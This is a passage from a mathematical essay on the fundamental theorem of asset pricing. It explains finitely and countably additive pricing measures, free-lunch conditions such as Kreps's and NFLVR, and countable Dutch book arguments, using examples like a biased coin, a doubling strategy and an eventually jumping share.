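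These trades approach a free ticket on the number 1, but none of them is a free ticket. In the finite proof, T contained the tickets that pay a dollar in a single outcome, and the pricing measure came from the shortest arrow between K and T. Here, for every N, K contains a point within 1/N of a ticket, but it does not contain the ticket itself, so there is no shortest arrow. Finance theorists repair the theorem by counting such limits as free lunches, even though no trade attains them.

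### What Ross's separation finds

Two convex sets that do not meet can always be separated if one of them is open, even when there is no shortest arrow between them. A set is open if, for each point in it, all sufficiently close points are also in it. Stephen Ross (1978), in *A Simple Approach to the Valuation of Risky Streams*, therefore assumed a notion of closeness under which the positive payoffs form an open set.

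That assumption is hard to meet when there are infinitely many outcomes. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, the only practical way is to consider bounded payoffs and measure the distance between two of them by their largest difference in any outcome. The open set then contains only payoffs that are at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome, except on a set of outcomes with reference probability zero. A payoff of $1 on the number 1, 50 cents on 2, a third of a dollar on 3 and so on is positive everywhere, but it is not in the open set, because subtracting even a hundredth of a cent in every outcome makes it negative for all sufficiently large numbers.

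So the separation requires only de Finetti's coherence condition, which is that no trade gains at least a fixed positive amount in every outcome. Ross's method then gives a price for every bounded payoff, and the price of any finite combination of payoffs is the same combination of their prices. As in the finite case, the price may be zero for a payoff that is never negative and may be positive. With infinitely many outcomes, the prices may also fail to come from a countably additive probability.

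Any finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive probability and a remainder called singular or pure. Ross's prices assign zero to every event with reference probability zero, and so does their remainder. We can then divide the outcomes into an infinite sequence of events that each have probability zero under the remainder, even though together they have probability 1.

 In Schachermayer's market the remainder is all there is. The prices force every whole number to have the same probability, which must be zero.

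### Giving away an asset that always pays

An agent that considers all positive whole numbers equally likely, in the finitely additive sense, will give away money. Suppose it owns an asset that pays 1/n dollars if the number n comes up, and someone offers to take the asset. For any N, the agent gives probability 1 to the number being larger than N, so it expects the asset to pay less than 1/N. That holds for every N, so the expected payoff is zero, and the agent will part with the asset for nothing, even though the asset pays something whichever number comes up.

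Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2018), in *Finitely additive equivalent martingale measures*, use this asset to show that a coherent price can allow arbitrage. The price of zero is coherent because an agent that gives away k units loses k/n dollars, and whatever k is, that loss falls below any fixed amount when n is large enough. Yet whoever takes the asset pays nothing and gains in every outcome, which is an arbitrage. It is also a Dutch book in the plain sense that the agent loses whatever happens. A countably additive probability cannot give this price, because it assigns some number a positive probability and so gives the asset a positive expected payoff.

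The asset that pays 1/n has a price of zero, which allows an arbitrage, so it is not an exception to the theorem. Kerry Back and Stanley Pliska describe a market where prices are only finitely additive even though there is no arbitrage. A share starts at $1 and halves every day until some day n, when it jumps to (n² + 2n + 2)/2ⁿ dollars and stays there. n can be any whole number, but the share always jumps eventually.

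On the first day, the share either falls to 50 cents or jumps to $2.50. The holder loses 50 cents or gains $1.50, so the price is fair only if the jump has a probability of ¼. If the share has not jumped before day n, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/(n + 1)² that it jumps that day. Multiplying this by the probability of no earlier jump gives 1/(2n(n + 1)) as the overall probability that the jump comes on day n. The first few values are ¼, 1/12 and 1/24, and the infinite series adds up to ½.

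The other half of the probability would belong to the outcome in which the share falls for ever, but there is no such outcome, so no countably additive probability fits these prices. Berti and colleagues show that a finitely additive one does, and that it can give every whole number a positive probability, which rules out arbitrage.

By trading the share, a bettor can construct a ticket for each day on which it might jump. The tickets for the first N days together cost slightly less than 50 cents and pay $1 if the share jumps by day N, and nothing otherwise. Tickets for all the days would cost 50 cents and pay $1 for certain, but buying them takes infinitely many trades.

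We could restore countable additivity by adding an outcome in which the share never jumps and assigning it the missing probability of one half. Anyone who knew that the share must jump would give this outcome probability zero and consider 50 cents a very good price for all the tickets. The apparent defect in how the agent adds up probabilities then becomes a disagreement about what can happen.

### A fair price for a biased coin

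An agent is certain that a coin is fair and that its flips are independent. Before each flip, it will take bets of any size on either side at even odds. The coin actually lands heads with probability 0.4, and a bettor knows this. The agent's probabilities add up correctly, but they differ from the bettor's from the start. Dalang and colleagues use a biased coin of this kind to show that their theorem fails when there is no last trading date.

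No finite set of bets is an arbitrage. Every sequence of n flips has a positive chance, whether the coin is fair or biased, so an arbitrage on the first n flips would have to lose on no sequence and gain on at least one. This is impossible because, at even odds, the payoffs of any combination of bets average to zero over all the sequences, so a combination that never loses never gains either.

The bettor can nevertheless come very close. Since the stakes may depend on earlier flips, the agent's even odds determine a price for every ticket on a finite number of flips. To get a ticket that pays $1 if the first two flips are both tails, for example, the bettor stakes 25 cents on tails and, after winning, stakes the resulting 50 cents on tails again. The ticket costs 25 cents, the probability of two tails with a fair coin. Tickets on longer runs work in the same way:

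| Number of flips | Ticket pays $1 on | Price at even odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 45 heads | $0.18 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | at most 450 heads | $0.0009 | 0.9994 |
| 10,000 | at most 4,500 heads | less than $10⁻²² | within 10⁻²² of 1 |

The bettor can buy, for less than a tenth of a cent, a ticket on a thousand flips that pays a dollar in all but about six cases in ten thousand. The bettor could still lose, so the trade is not an arbitrage, but the possible loss and its probability both shrink as the number of flips grows. A bettor who reinvests the winnings can do even better.

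The law of large numbers explains why no pricing measure can be equivalent to the reference probability. A fair coin's probability is the only countably additive one that gives even odds on every flip, whatever came before. Under it, the proportion of heads converges to ½ with probability 1. Under the reference probability, the proportion converges to 0.4 with probability 1, so each measure assigns probability 0 to an event that has probability 1 under the other.

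We can see the same failure develop flip by flip using the weights from the one-period proof. To turn the biased coin into a fair one, we multiply the probability of a sequence by 1.25 for each head and by 5/6 for each tail. After a thousand flips with 400 heads, which is typical for the biased coin, the product is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The product is positive after any finite number of flips but tends to zero, so the weights cannot define an equivalent probability in the limit.

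### When a finitely additive pricing measure exists

Berti and colleagues proved a two-part theorem that establishes exactly when finitely additive prices can be used instead. Let L be the set of total gains that bettors can achieve by combining finitely many bets, and assume that each gain is bounded. For a trade X in L, let W(X) be its worst loss, ignoring events with reference probability zero. If X always gains at least some positive amount, W(X) is negative.

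1. There is a finitely additive probability P that gives every trade in L an expected gain of zero, and gives probability zero to every event that has reference probability zero, if and only if no trade in L gains at least some fixed positive amount with reference probability 1.
2. P can also be equivalent to the reference probability if and only if there are a number c > 0 and a countably additive probability Q, equivalent to the reference probability, such that c × E_Q(X) ≤ W(X) for every X in L.

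The condition in part 1 is again coherence. The inequality in part 2 limits a trade's expected gain under Q to 1/c times its worst loss.

Part 2 follows from part 1. If the inequality holds, pricing each trade X at −c × E_Q(X) is coherent, so these prices come from some finitely additive probability P₁. Mixing P₁ and Q in the ratio 1 to c gives every trade an expected gain of zero, because the weighted expected gains under P₁ and Q cancel. Because the mixture includes Q, it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the reference probability.

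The existence of an equivalent P, as in part 2, rules out arbitrage, and the absence of arbitrage guarantees the P in part 1, but neither converse holds. The coin allows no arbitrage but fails part 2, and the asset that pays 1/n satisfies part 1 but allows an arbitrage.

In the coin example, the ticket on a thousand flips can lose at most its price, about $0.0009, and its expected gain under the reference probability is nearly a dollar, so c can be at most about 0.0009. The ticket on ten thousand flips requires c to be below 10⁻²¹, and the bound tends to zero as the number of flips grows. Choosing a different Q does not help, because under any Q equivalent to the reference probability, the proportion of heads also converges to 0.4. The chance of winning therefore still tends to 1 while the price tends to zero.

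Part 1 does apply to the coin, so there is a P of the kind it describes. P must assign every finite run of flips the same probability as a fair coin would, so under P the probability of at most 450 heads in a thousand flips is below 0.001. P must also assign probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference probability, so under P the long-run proportion of heads is 0.4 with probability 1. Only a probability that is finitely but not countably additive can meet both requirements. P gives an agent no usable guidance about the coin, because it matches the fair coin on every bet that anyone will ever settle.

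The answer also depends on which bets are allowed. In *Two Versions of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2014), bettors must fix their stake on each flip in advance. A combination of such bets can lose exactly as much as it can gain, because every pattern of heads and tails is possible and swapping heads and tails turns any gain into an equal loss. The inequality in part 2 then holds with c = 1, and an equivalent finitely additive P exists, even for the biased coin. No countably additive P exists, because the flips would have an average heads probability of ½ but a long-run proportion of heads of 0.4.

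*Two Versions* also gives the corresponding condition for countable additivity, which covers unbounded bets too. An equivalent, countably additive pricing measure exists if and only if, for some Q equivalent to the reference probability, the expected gain on every trade is finite and at most a fixed multiple of its expected loss. The expected loss is the average loss, with every gain counted as zero. For finitely additive prices, it was enough to compare the expected gain with the worst loss.

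That difference explains the example of the share that must eventually jump. A bettor who buys tickets on the first N days risks nearly 50 cents to gain slightly more than 50 cents. The worst loss stays close to 50 cents however large N is, so the trade stays within the limit for finitely additive prices. But under any countably additive Q, the chance that the share has not jumped by day N tends to zero as N grows. The expected loss therefore tends to zero too, while the gain does not shrink. In the coin example, even the worst loss tends to zero.

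### Losing to someone who knows more

An agent doesn't need to know how the number is drawn to take the asset that pays 1/n, because it could work out for itself that the asset pays something in every outcome. But to profit from the coin, the agent has to know about the bias. To someone who doesn't know this, a ticket on at most 450 heads is a cheap bet that will probably lose.

The agent with the coin satisfies every requirement on beliefs discussed so far. Its probabilities are countably additive, its prices match them, and it expects to break even on every trade. It sold each ticket for exactly what the ticket was worth by the agent's own values, which are the values Omohundro's definition of exploitation uses.

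The positions can also be reversed. Suppose the coin is fair, but the other party is certain that heads has a probability of 0.4 and prices bets accordingly. That party will sell a ticket that pays $1 on at least 451 heads in a thousand flips for about $0.0006, and the agent will expect it to pay 999 times in a thousand. Each thinks the other's prices offer an almost certain profit. Which of them is open to exploitation depends on the coin, so we cannot tell from their prices.

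The agent keeps offering even odds after several thousand flips with 40% heads, because it started out certain that the coin was fair, and correct updating never lowers a probability of 1. An agent that had given even a small initial probability to a bias of this size would have stopped by then. Ruling out the truth at the beginning is a serious mistake, but neither coherence nor countable additivity forbids it. A rule against it would have to require open-mindedness about the facts, and that requirement needs its own defence.

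Of the two pressures in Omohundro's argument, competition and self-inspection, only competition works against mispriced coins, because competitors who know the coin will take the agent's money. A machine that searched its own prices for combinations that lose in every outcome could find the asset that pays 1/n and correct its price, but it would find nothing wrong with the coin's price. If a machine stays solvent among well-informed bettors, this may be partly because it knows a lot about what it bets on, which is different from having consistent beliefs.

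## The no-free-lunch conditions and the prices they allow

No trade in the lottery market yields a free ticket on the number 1, but a bettor can come within a cent of one by combining a hundred bets. In 1981, David Kreps proposed counting such approximations as exploitation. Under this stricter test, the theorem holds again for infinitely many outcomes and bets, and the pricing measure is countably additive. The test depends on how closeness between payoffs is defined, and later versions also limit how much the bettor may lose along the way.

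### Kreps's free lunch

Let K again be the set of total gains that a bettor can achieve at zero cost. Kreps enlarges K by letting the bettor throw money away. The larger set, C, contains every payoff that some gain in K matches or beats in all outcomes. Kreps then adds the limits of payoffs in C. A free lunch is a payoff in the resulting set that is never negative and has a positive reference probability of being positive. The no-free-lunch (NFL) condition is that no such payoff exists.

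Ross measured the distance between two payoffs by their largest difference in any outcome, and could guarantee only finitely additive prices. For bounded payoffs, Kreps's theorem uses the weak-star topology, which compares expected values instead. Imagine a panel of finitely many judges, each with a countably additive probability that gives zero to every event the reference probability rules out. A payoff is close to a target if every judge on the panel expects nearly the same amount from both. The target is a limit of C if, for every panel and every margin of error, C contains a payoff that passes. (The Mackey topology, which Kreps's theorem can also use, is stricter about closeness in general but gives a convex set like C the same limits.)

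The difference matters for the share that must eventually jump. The tickets on its first N days cost almost 50 cents in total, and for every judge the chance that none of them pays its dollar tends to zero as N grows. The trades therefore approach a sure gain of 50 cents, which is a free lunch. By Ross's measure they stay far from that gain, because the worst possible loss remains close to 50 cents.

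Kreps's theorem states that there is no free lunch if and only if some countably additive probability, equivalent to the reference probability, gives every traded bet an expected gain of zero. One direction is quick. Under a pricing measure, no payoff in C has a positive expected value, and limits cannot change that because the measure could itself sit on the panel. Schachermayer (1992), in *Martingale Measures for Discrete Time Processes with Infinite Horizon*, gives a compact proof of the other direction:

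1. Take any event with positive reference probability. If there is no free lunch, the ticket on that event lies outside C and its limits. A closed convex set and a single point can always be separated, even in infinite dimensions, so there is a way of weighting outcomes that gives the ticket a positive value and everything in C a value of at most zero. Since the judges' probabilities were countably additive, so are the weights.
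2. The weights cannot be negative. C contains every payoff that only loses money, and a loss on an event with negative weight would have a positive value.
3. The weights may still be zero on other events. Add together the weights for different events, suitably scaled, so that the total is positive over as large a set of outcomes as possible. If this set missed an event with positive reference probability, step 1 would supply further weights to add.
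4. Rescale the total to 1. Bettors can take either side of every bet, and neither side has a positive expected gain, so the expected gain is zero.

There may be no shortest arrow here from which to get the weights, but adding the limits to C lets us separate C from one ticket at a time. J. A. Yan had independently proved a similar result in another context, and mathematicians now call the result the Kreps–Yan theorem.

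### Why the bettor must be able to throw money away

Schachermayer constructs a market in which a theorem about exploitation depends on wasting money. Someone draws a whole number, with a chance of ½ for 1, ¼ for 2 and so on, and tosses a fair coin. Bet n breaks even if the number is below n and loses 2⁻ⁿ dollars if it is above n. If the number is exactly n, the bet gains 2ⁿ dollars on tails and 2⁵ⁿ dollars on heads. For example, the first bet gains $2 or $32 if the number is 1, and otherwise loses 50 cents.

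A bettor who takes one unit of each of the first ten bets gains at least $2 if the number is ten or less. Otherwise, with probability 1 in 1,024, the bettor loses just under a dollar. The chance of losing tends to zero as more bets are added. No pricing measure can exist, because under any countably additive probability the expected gain eventually exceeds a dollar.

Yet these gains do not converge to any bounded payoff. To avoid losing on tails, the bettor needs enough of each new bet to cover the losses on earlier ones, and that same holding pays 16ⁿ times as much on heads, so the expected gain grows without limit. If we took limits of the trades themselves, we would find no free lunch in this market. But if the bettor discards everything above a dollar, the payoff converges to a sure dollar. Free disposal means that a payoff better than a free ticket counts as at least as good as the ticket.

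### Putting a limit on the loss

Kreps's condition has a practical weakness. It judges how close a trade is to a free lunch using only finitely many probability measures at a time, and an enormous loss barely counts if each of them makes it sufficiently unlikely. A trade can therefore be close to a free lunch and still be ruinous. Schachermayer objects that only "rather imprudent arbitrageurs" would pursue such trades.

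The limits are also hard to interpret. Each panel may have a trade that satisfies it even though no single sequence of trades eventually satisfies every panel. Mathematicians then need nets, which are generalised sequences whose index set need not be the whole numbers. In *Free Lunch*, Kardaras (2010) considers the definition unintuitive for this reason. In *Non-Arbitrage and the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Delbaen and Schachermayer (1997) say the economic meaning of nets is unclear.

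Schachermayer's alternative, "no free lunch with bounded risk", forbids any sequence of trades that each lose at most one dollar and whose gains converge, outcome by outcome, to a payoff that is never negative and is positive with positive probability. For example, suppose a share costs $1 and each day its price is multiplied by 2.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. An up day and a down day together multiply the price by 1.25, so in the long run it grows without limit. A bettor can buy the share and sell it as soon as it reaches $2, or on day n if it hasn't by then. The bettor never loses more than the original dollar, and the probability of gaining at least a dollar tends to 1 as n grows.

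For infinitely many discrete trading dates, Schachermayer proves that this condition holds exactly when an equivalent pricing measure exists, with no restriction on the size of payoffs. The theorem therefore determines how much mispricing an infinite series of bets can contain under this condition. Let the nth bet gain 1 + αₙ dollars or lose 1 − αₙ, each with reference probability ½. An agent that offers this bet for free prices it as though the probability of a gain were (1 − αₙ)/2. A theorem of Kakutani implies that an equivalent pricing measure exists if and only if the sum α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … is finite.

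If the edges αₙ are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the sum of their squares is finite and there is no free lunch, although the agent has misjudged every one of infinitely many bets. If they are 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/√4 and so on, the sum of squares is infinite and a free lunch exists, even though the edge still tends to zero. Schachermayer remarks that, for a market, requiring the edge to shrink this quickly may be "an unpalatable assumption". An agent stays unexploited over an infinite future only if its odds approach the reference odds fast enough.

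Delbaen had proved a similar theorem for prices that move continuously, and Schachermayer extended it to bounded prices that jump only at predictable times, such as an election or an earnings announcement. The condition is not sufficient in general. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Delbaen and Schachermayer constructed prices that offer no free lunch with bounded risk to anyone limited to finitely many trades, yet have no equivalent pricing measure. To extend the theorem further, they had to let traders adjust their holdings continuously.

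### Doubling up

An old problem with allowing infinitely many trades is that a bettor can then profit from fair bets with probability 1. The bettor stakes $1 on a fair coin at even odds and doubles the stake after each loss. The first win recovers all the losses and leaves a profit of $1. After n straight losses, which have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ, the bettor owes 2ⁿ − 1 dollars. If the rounds speed up so that infinitely many fit into an hour, the bettor wins at some point in that hour with probability 1.

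Every bet was fair, and the agent on the other side knew the coin's exact probabilities. If doubling counted as exploitation, no odds on a coin would be safe. Harrison and Pliska had already suggested excluding doubling by restricting the bettor's strategies, and Delbaen and Schachermayer do so with a finite credit line. A strategy is admissible if its running loss never exceeds some fixed amount. With a credit line of $1,000, the doubler must stop after nine losses, owing $511, because a tenth loss would bring the debt to $1,023. The strategy then gains $1 with probability 511/512 and loses $511 with probability 1/512, so its average gain is zero.

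The agent's side of the doubling strategy is admissible because the agent never risks more than a dollar. The agent collects the bettor's growing losses until the bettor's first win, and is then certain to end exactly one dollar down. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* calls this a "suicide strategy" and compares it to leaving all one's winnings on the roulette table until the first loss. So it is the bettor's limited credit that protects an agent with fair prices.

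### Within a cent of a free gain

With admissible strategies, Delbaen and Schachermayer could use a simpler notion of approach. Their condition is no free lunch with vanishing risk, or NFLVR. It fails if there is some payoff g, never negative and positive with positive probability, such that for every n an admissible strategy achieves at least

g − 1/n

in every outcome, apart from a set of probability zero. If n is 100, the trader ends up at most one cent short of g. A trader who is willing to risk only a hundredth of a cent can aim for the same g with another strategy.

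The lottery trades fail this test, with g equal to the ticket on the number 1. The mispriced coin also fails, because the price of the bettor's tickets tends to zero. But the doubling strategy with growing credit lines gives no free lunch of this kind, because its worst loss grows too.

Delbaen and Schachermayer proved two versions of the theorem. Both concern finitely many assets whose prices are semimartingales, roughly the processes for which gains from continuous trading can be defined mathematically.

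- In the 1994 version, prices are locally bounded, which means that we can follow them up to a sequence of stopping times, eventually covering the whole period, and keep them within a fixed bound each time. NFLVR then holds if and only if an equivalent probability makes the prices a local martingale. A local martingale is a process that becomes a martingale when we stop it at suitable times, again eventually covering the whole period.
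- The later version, by Delbaen and Schachermayer (1998), drops the bound. NFLVR then holds if and only if an equivalent probability makes the prices a sigma-martingale. This is a process whose gains form a local martingale once we scale the holdings, at each moment, by a positive factor chosen in advance.

Scaling holdings in this way leaves the available gains unchanged, since a trader can hold more units to compensate. The word "local" allows more surprising prices. *Fundamental Theorem of Discrete Asset Pricing* (Fukasawa, 2026) describes an asset that starts at $1 and, at infinitely many times before a final date, either doubles or falls to zero with equal probability. Once it reaches zero, it stays there. By the final date the asset is worthless with probability 1, but NFLVR holds because its price is a local martingale.

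An agent pays a dollar for this asset, which will certainly end up worth nothing. To profit from the agent, a bettor would have to sell the asset short, and the bettor's running loss could reach any size before the price collapsed, so no fixed credit line would be enough. If the agent never asked for collateral in the meantime, the bettor would keep the dollar.

Yan proved a version of the theorem that excludes such prices by changing the credit rule. A trader in an asset with a positive price may owe up to a fixed multiple of the sum of one dollar and the asset's current price, rather than a fixed amount. This permits the short sale, because the trader never owes more than the asset is worth. With these strategies allowed, NFLVR holds if and only if an equivalent probability makes prices a true martingale. An agent willing to pay a dollar for the asset can therefore be exploited under Yan's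 rule, though not under the fixed limit.

Sometimes no limits are necessary. Fukasawa assumes that prices come from a grid, with only finitely many possible prices in any bounded range, while trading and information remain continuous. For finitely many assets with locally bounded prices over a finite period, plain no arbitrage then implies NFLVR and Kreps's condition. This is because each price path has a number R, the same for every strategy, such that a trader with a credit line of ε can gain at most ε(R − 1), which shrinks to zero as ε does. Each price can change only finitely often along any path, so the theorem does not cover an endless series of coin flips.

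*Free Lunches with Vanishing Risks Most Likely Exist* (2025) disputes that NFLVR holds in real markets, and points out that common methods for pricing very long-dated pension and insurance contracts assume that it does. If the paper is right, these free lunches may persist even in a market full of people looking for gains.

### How trading through time restores countable additivity

Under NFLVR, the set C already contains all its weak-star limits, which *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* calls "a little miracle". The theorem therefore gives a countably additive measure, although we would expect only finitely additive prices from a condition that measures closeness by the largest difference, as Ross did. It also follows that NFLVR and Kreps's condition coincide for admissible strategies. *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026) uses this equivalence in its treatment of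 markets with several agents.

The proof is long and technical, but its first step is simple and depends on being able to trade partway through. Suppose an admissible strategy never finishes more than $1 down but is sometimes $5 down at noon. A trader could wait until noon and then copy the strategy only if it was $5 down. The trader would gain at least $4 in those cases and nothing in the others, which is an arbitrage. So without arbitrage, an admissible strategy that never finishes more than $1 down is never more than $1 down along the way.

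Delbaen and Schachermayer show that if each strategy in a sequence risks at most $1, we can make the final gains converge by mixing later strategies in the sequence. NFLVR prevents the limit from being infinite. The limit may not be the gain from any strategy, but some admissible strategy does at least as well, so with free disposal the limit is in C. By the Krein–Šmulian theorem, C contains all its weak-star limits if it contains limits of this bounded kind.

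The argument also depends on allowing a large set of strategies. Delbaen and Schachermayer say that because their condition is weaker than Kreps's, they have to consider general admissible strategies, which may trade infinitely often. For example, a bettor who may continue until the jump can buy all the tickets on the share that must eventually jump and be sure of a profit. The running loss never exceeds 50 cents, so the strategy is admissible and the prices allow an ordinary arbitrage.

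### An arbitrary list of bets

An agent might offer bets on any list of propositions, with nothing linking the bets as a share price links trades on successive days. Berti and colleagues apply the same condition, with closeness measured by the largest difference, to an arbitrary family of bounded bets. Every family with an equivalent, finitely additive pricing probability satisfies it. The converse holds if the reference probability puts all its weight on countably many outcomes; they left other cases open. They note that the condition looks just like NFLVR, and that the basic difference is in which bets are available.

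*A new perspective on the fundamental theorem of asset pricing* (Cuchiero, Klein and Teichmann, 2014) gives an example of what can go wrong with infinitely many assets. An agent offers even odds on each of infinitely many independent propositions, whose chances of being false, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, are all positive but tend to zero. All the bets settle at the same moment, and a bettor can combine finitely many of them.

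A combination can lose exactly as much as it can gain, as with stakes fixed in advance on the coin. If the worst loss shrinks to zero, so must the gain, and the prices pass the test. But a pricing measure would have to give each proposition a ½ chance of being false. No countably additive probability equivalent to the reference probability can do this, because under it those chances would have to tend to zero along with p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.

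A bettor who takes only the millionth bet will almost certainly win a dollar but could still lose one. Cuchiero and colleagues repair the theorem by treating limits of portfolios as portfolios. In this market, the single bets converge to a sure gain of a dollar, which then counts as an arbitrage. Their version of NFLVR, applied to the enlarged set of portfolios, holds exactly when there is an equivalent, countably additive probability under which no portfolio has a positive expected gain.

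They count a limit only if the portfolios in the sequence all respect the same credit line. Without that restriction, they show, a sequence of portfolios in fairly priced assets can converge to a gain that rises steadily and with certainty, much as in the doubling strategy. An agent with fair prices would then count as exploitable. If they counted too few limits, the agent with the even odds would pass as unexploitable.

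The conditions compare as follows. In each case the pricing measure is equivalent to the reference probability.

| Condition | What it forbids | Measure obtained | Setting required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrage | A single trade that never loses and may gain | Countably additive | Finitely many assets and dates |
| No free lunch (Kreps) | Weak-star limits, after throwing money away | Countably additive | Any family of bounded bets |
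| No free lunch with bounded risk | Limits of a sequence of trades with one cap on their losses | Countably additive | Infinitely many discrete dates, or bounded prices that jump only at predictable times |
| NFLVR | Limits of trades whose worst loss shrinks to zero | Countably additive; prices are local or sigma-martingales | Finitely many assets and admissible strategies through time |
| The NFLVR test on a list of bets | The same limits, for finite combinations of bets | Sometimes only finitely additive | Bounded bets and a reference probability on countably many outcomes |
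| NFLVR for infinitely many assets | The same limits, with limits of portfolios under one credit line counted as portfolios | Countably additive; no portfolio has a positive expected gain | Infinitely many assets and admissible strategies through time |

NFLVR alone therefore does not imply that an unexploitable agent has countably additive probabilities. The argument also needs either the agent's bets to have the structure of trading through time, or the exploiter to be allowed to count limits that no finite combination of bets attains.

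### The range of prices that remains

Even when these conditions guarantee a countably additive measure, they seldom determine a single price for a bet the agent has not yet priced. In the finite market with the bond and the share, both ends of the new ticket's price range allowed an arbitrage, but with infinitely many outcomes, the ends may be free of arbitrage.

A simplified version of an example in *No Arbitrage* shows how. Choose a number ω at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let g be ω − 1/6 if ω is below ⅓, and zero otherwise. Suppose the agent prices all bets with finite variance whose payoffs are uncorrelated with g, each at its expected value. The pricing measures then multiply the reference probability by

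1 + μg, where μ can be any number from −6 to 6.

A new ticket pays $1 if ω lies between 1/6 and ⅓. Its price is 1/6 + μ/72 dollars, so it can cost from 8⅓ to 25 cents, inclusive. At 25 cents, μ is 6 and the weight for ω below ⅓ is 6ω. This weight is zero only at ω = 0, which already had probability zero, so the measure is still equivalent to the reference probability. In a finite market, by contrast, an extreme pricing measure must give zero probability to some possible outcome.

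*No Arbitrage* also reports two results for more structured markets. Delbaen showed that if share prices move continuously and there is no free lunch, the ends of the range are never consistent prices for a bounded payoff, unless the range is a single point. Philippe Artzner and David Heath found a market with infinitely many assets in which the ends are always included. These results don't narrow the range. A ticket on the same event can cost three times as much for one unexploitable agent as for another, even though both have set the same prices for the other bets.

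### Continuity as an assumption about the agent

Harrison and Kreps connected these prices to preferences in 1979, before Kreps defined a free lunch. They call a set of prices viable if some agent could face them and be content not to trade. The agent must prefer more money to less, and its preferences must be continuous and convex. Convexity roughly means that the agent does not object to mixing acceptable payoffs. Prices are viable if and only if they extend to a continuous price for every payoff, with a positive price for any payoff that never loses and may gain.

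If such an extension exists, we can construct the agent by having it rank payoffs by their prices, so that by its own standards it gains nothing from any zero-cost trade. Conversely, if an agent is content with its present position, none of the payoffs it strictly prefers is available for free. The set of those payoffs is open because the agent's preferences are continuous, and an open convex set that contains none of the free trades can always be separated from them. Harrison and Kreps thus derive the open set from the agent's preferences, whereas Ross had to assume it.

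If we measure closeness by the largest difference between payoffs, continuity requires only that a sufficiently small change in every payoff does not reverse a strict preference. An agent that considers all whole numbers equally likely can satisfy this. Weak-star continuity is more demanding. If an agent strictly prefers one payoff to another, it must still prefer it after we subtract a million dollars from it in every outcome above N, provided N is large enough. The agent with the uniform lottery violates this because, for every N, it is certain that the number will be above N. Requiring weak-star continuity therefore excludes merely finitely additive beliefs.

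An example in Schachermayer's survey of Kreps's work shows how much can depend on the choice of topology. The outcomes are the whole numbers, and every traded bet pays the same on 1 and 2, the same on 3 and 4, and so on. A ticket on the first pair costs 50 cents, a ticket on the second costs 25 cents, and the price keeps halving with each later pair. A natural pricing measure splits each pair's price equally between its two numbers. Schachermayer picks an unusual topology under which this measure is not continuous. There is still no free lunch, but every continuous extension of the prices assigns zero to tickets on all sufficiently large even numbers. The prices are therefore not viable under that topology, even though they fit a countably additive probability.

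One can also weaken the assumption that everyone agrees on which events are impossible. *Finance Without Probabilistic Prior Assumptions* (2011) proves a version of the Harrison–Kreps theorem without a reference probability, for payoffs that vary continuously with the outcome. Burzoni, Riedel and Soner (2017), in *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty*, replace the shared probability with a shared ordering of payoffs. Viability and the absence of arbitrage remain equivalent, but the prices need only be sublinear, so a combination of payoffs may cost less than its parts do separately, and an agent with such prices need not have a single probability.

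## Whether infinitely many bets can force beliefs to be countably additive

Weak-star continuity excludes merely finitely additive beliefs, but only for an agent whose preferences are already continuous in that sense. Philosophers have looked for a more direct argument, in which the agent accepts infinitely many bets and loses money for certain. Leonard Savage's standard postulates for expected utility derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but the probabilities need only be finitely additive. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, notes that an agent can therefore maximise expected utility and still be open to money pumps, or be indifferent between an act and another that does better in every outcome.

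### A Dutch book with infinitely many bets

Ernest Adams published an argument of this sort in 1962, and Jon Williamson published another in 1999. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the construction. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be exclusive events, and let A be the event that one of them happens. By finite additivity, the agent's price for a ticket on A is at least the total price of tickets on the first n events, however large n is. The infinite sum of those prices therefore cannot exceed the price of A, but it can fall short by some amount d. If it does:

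1. The agent buys a ticket on A.
2. It sells a ticket on each of A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and is now down by d.
3. If A does not happen, no ticket pays. If A does happen, exactly one of the tickets the agent sold pays a dollar, and the agent's own ticket on A covers it.

The agent loses d in every outcome.

Suppose someone picks a number strictly between 0 and 1. For each whole number m from 2 up, an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is below 1/m, at a price of 1/m dollars plus ten cents. The ticket on "below ½" costs 60 cents, the ticket on "below ⅓" costs about 43 cents, and the price stays above ten cents however large m is. In effect, the agent gives a probability of one tenth to the number being smaller than every positive fraction, although it knows that the number is positive. By finite additivity, a ticket on "at least ⅓ but below ½" costs the difference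 between the first two prices, about 17 cents. A ticket on "at least ¼ but below ⅓" costs about 8 cents, and the infinitely many tickets in this series cost 50 cents in total. Together they cover every positive number below ½, so they pay exactly when the 60-cent ticket does. If the agent buys the 60-cent ticket and sells all the others, it loses ten cents whatever the number is.

The book works only if the agent has priced the tickets on the gaps. *Coherence of countably many bets* (Stern and Kadane, 2013) shows that an agent that prices only the "below 1/m" tickets is safe, even against infinite combinations, provided the sizes of the gains and losses in each outcome have a finite total. If the number is above ½, every ticket is worthless, so the prices of all tickets bought and sold must have a finite total. Each ticket costs more than ten cents, so the number of tickets is finite too.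 All but finitely many of the bets then add up to almost nothing, so any fixed sure loss would already show up in a finite combination, which is impossible because the agent's prices are coherent. Yet no countably additive probability fits these prices, because the price of "below 1/m" would have to tend to zero.

### Why de Finetti allowed only finitely many bets

De Finetti's coherence condition excludes the book because it allows only finite combinations of bets. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, traces this position to a 1930 paper and to the open letters de Finetti then exchanged with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. On this view, the gain from infinitely many bets has no clear meaning until we add conditions on how the sums converge, and those conditions have nothing to do with the ordinary meaning of probability.

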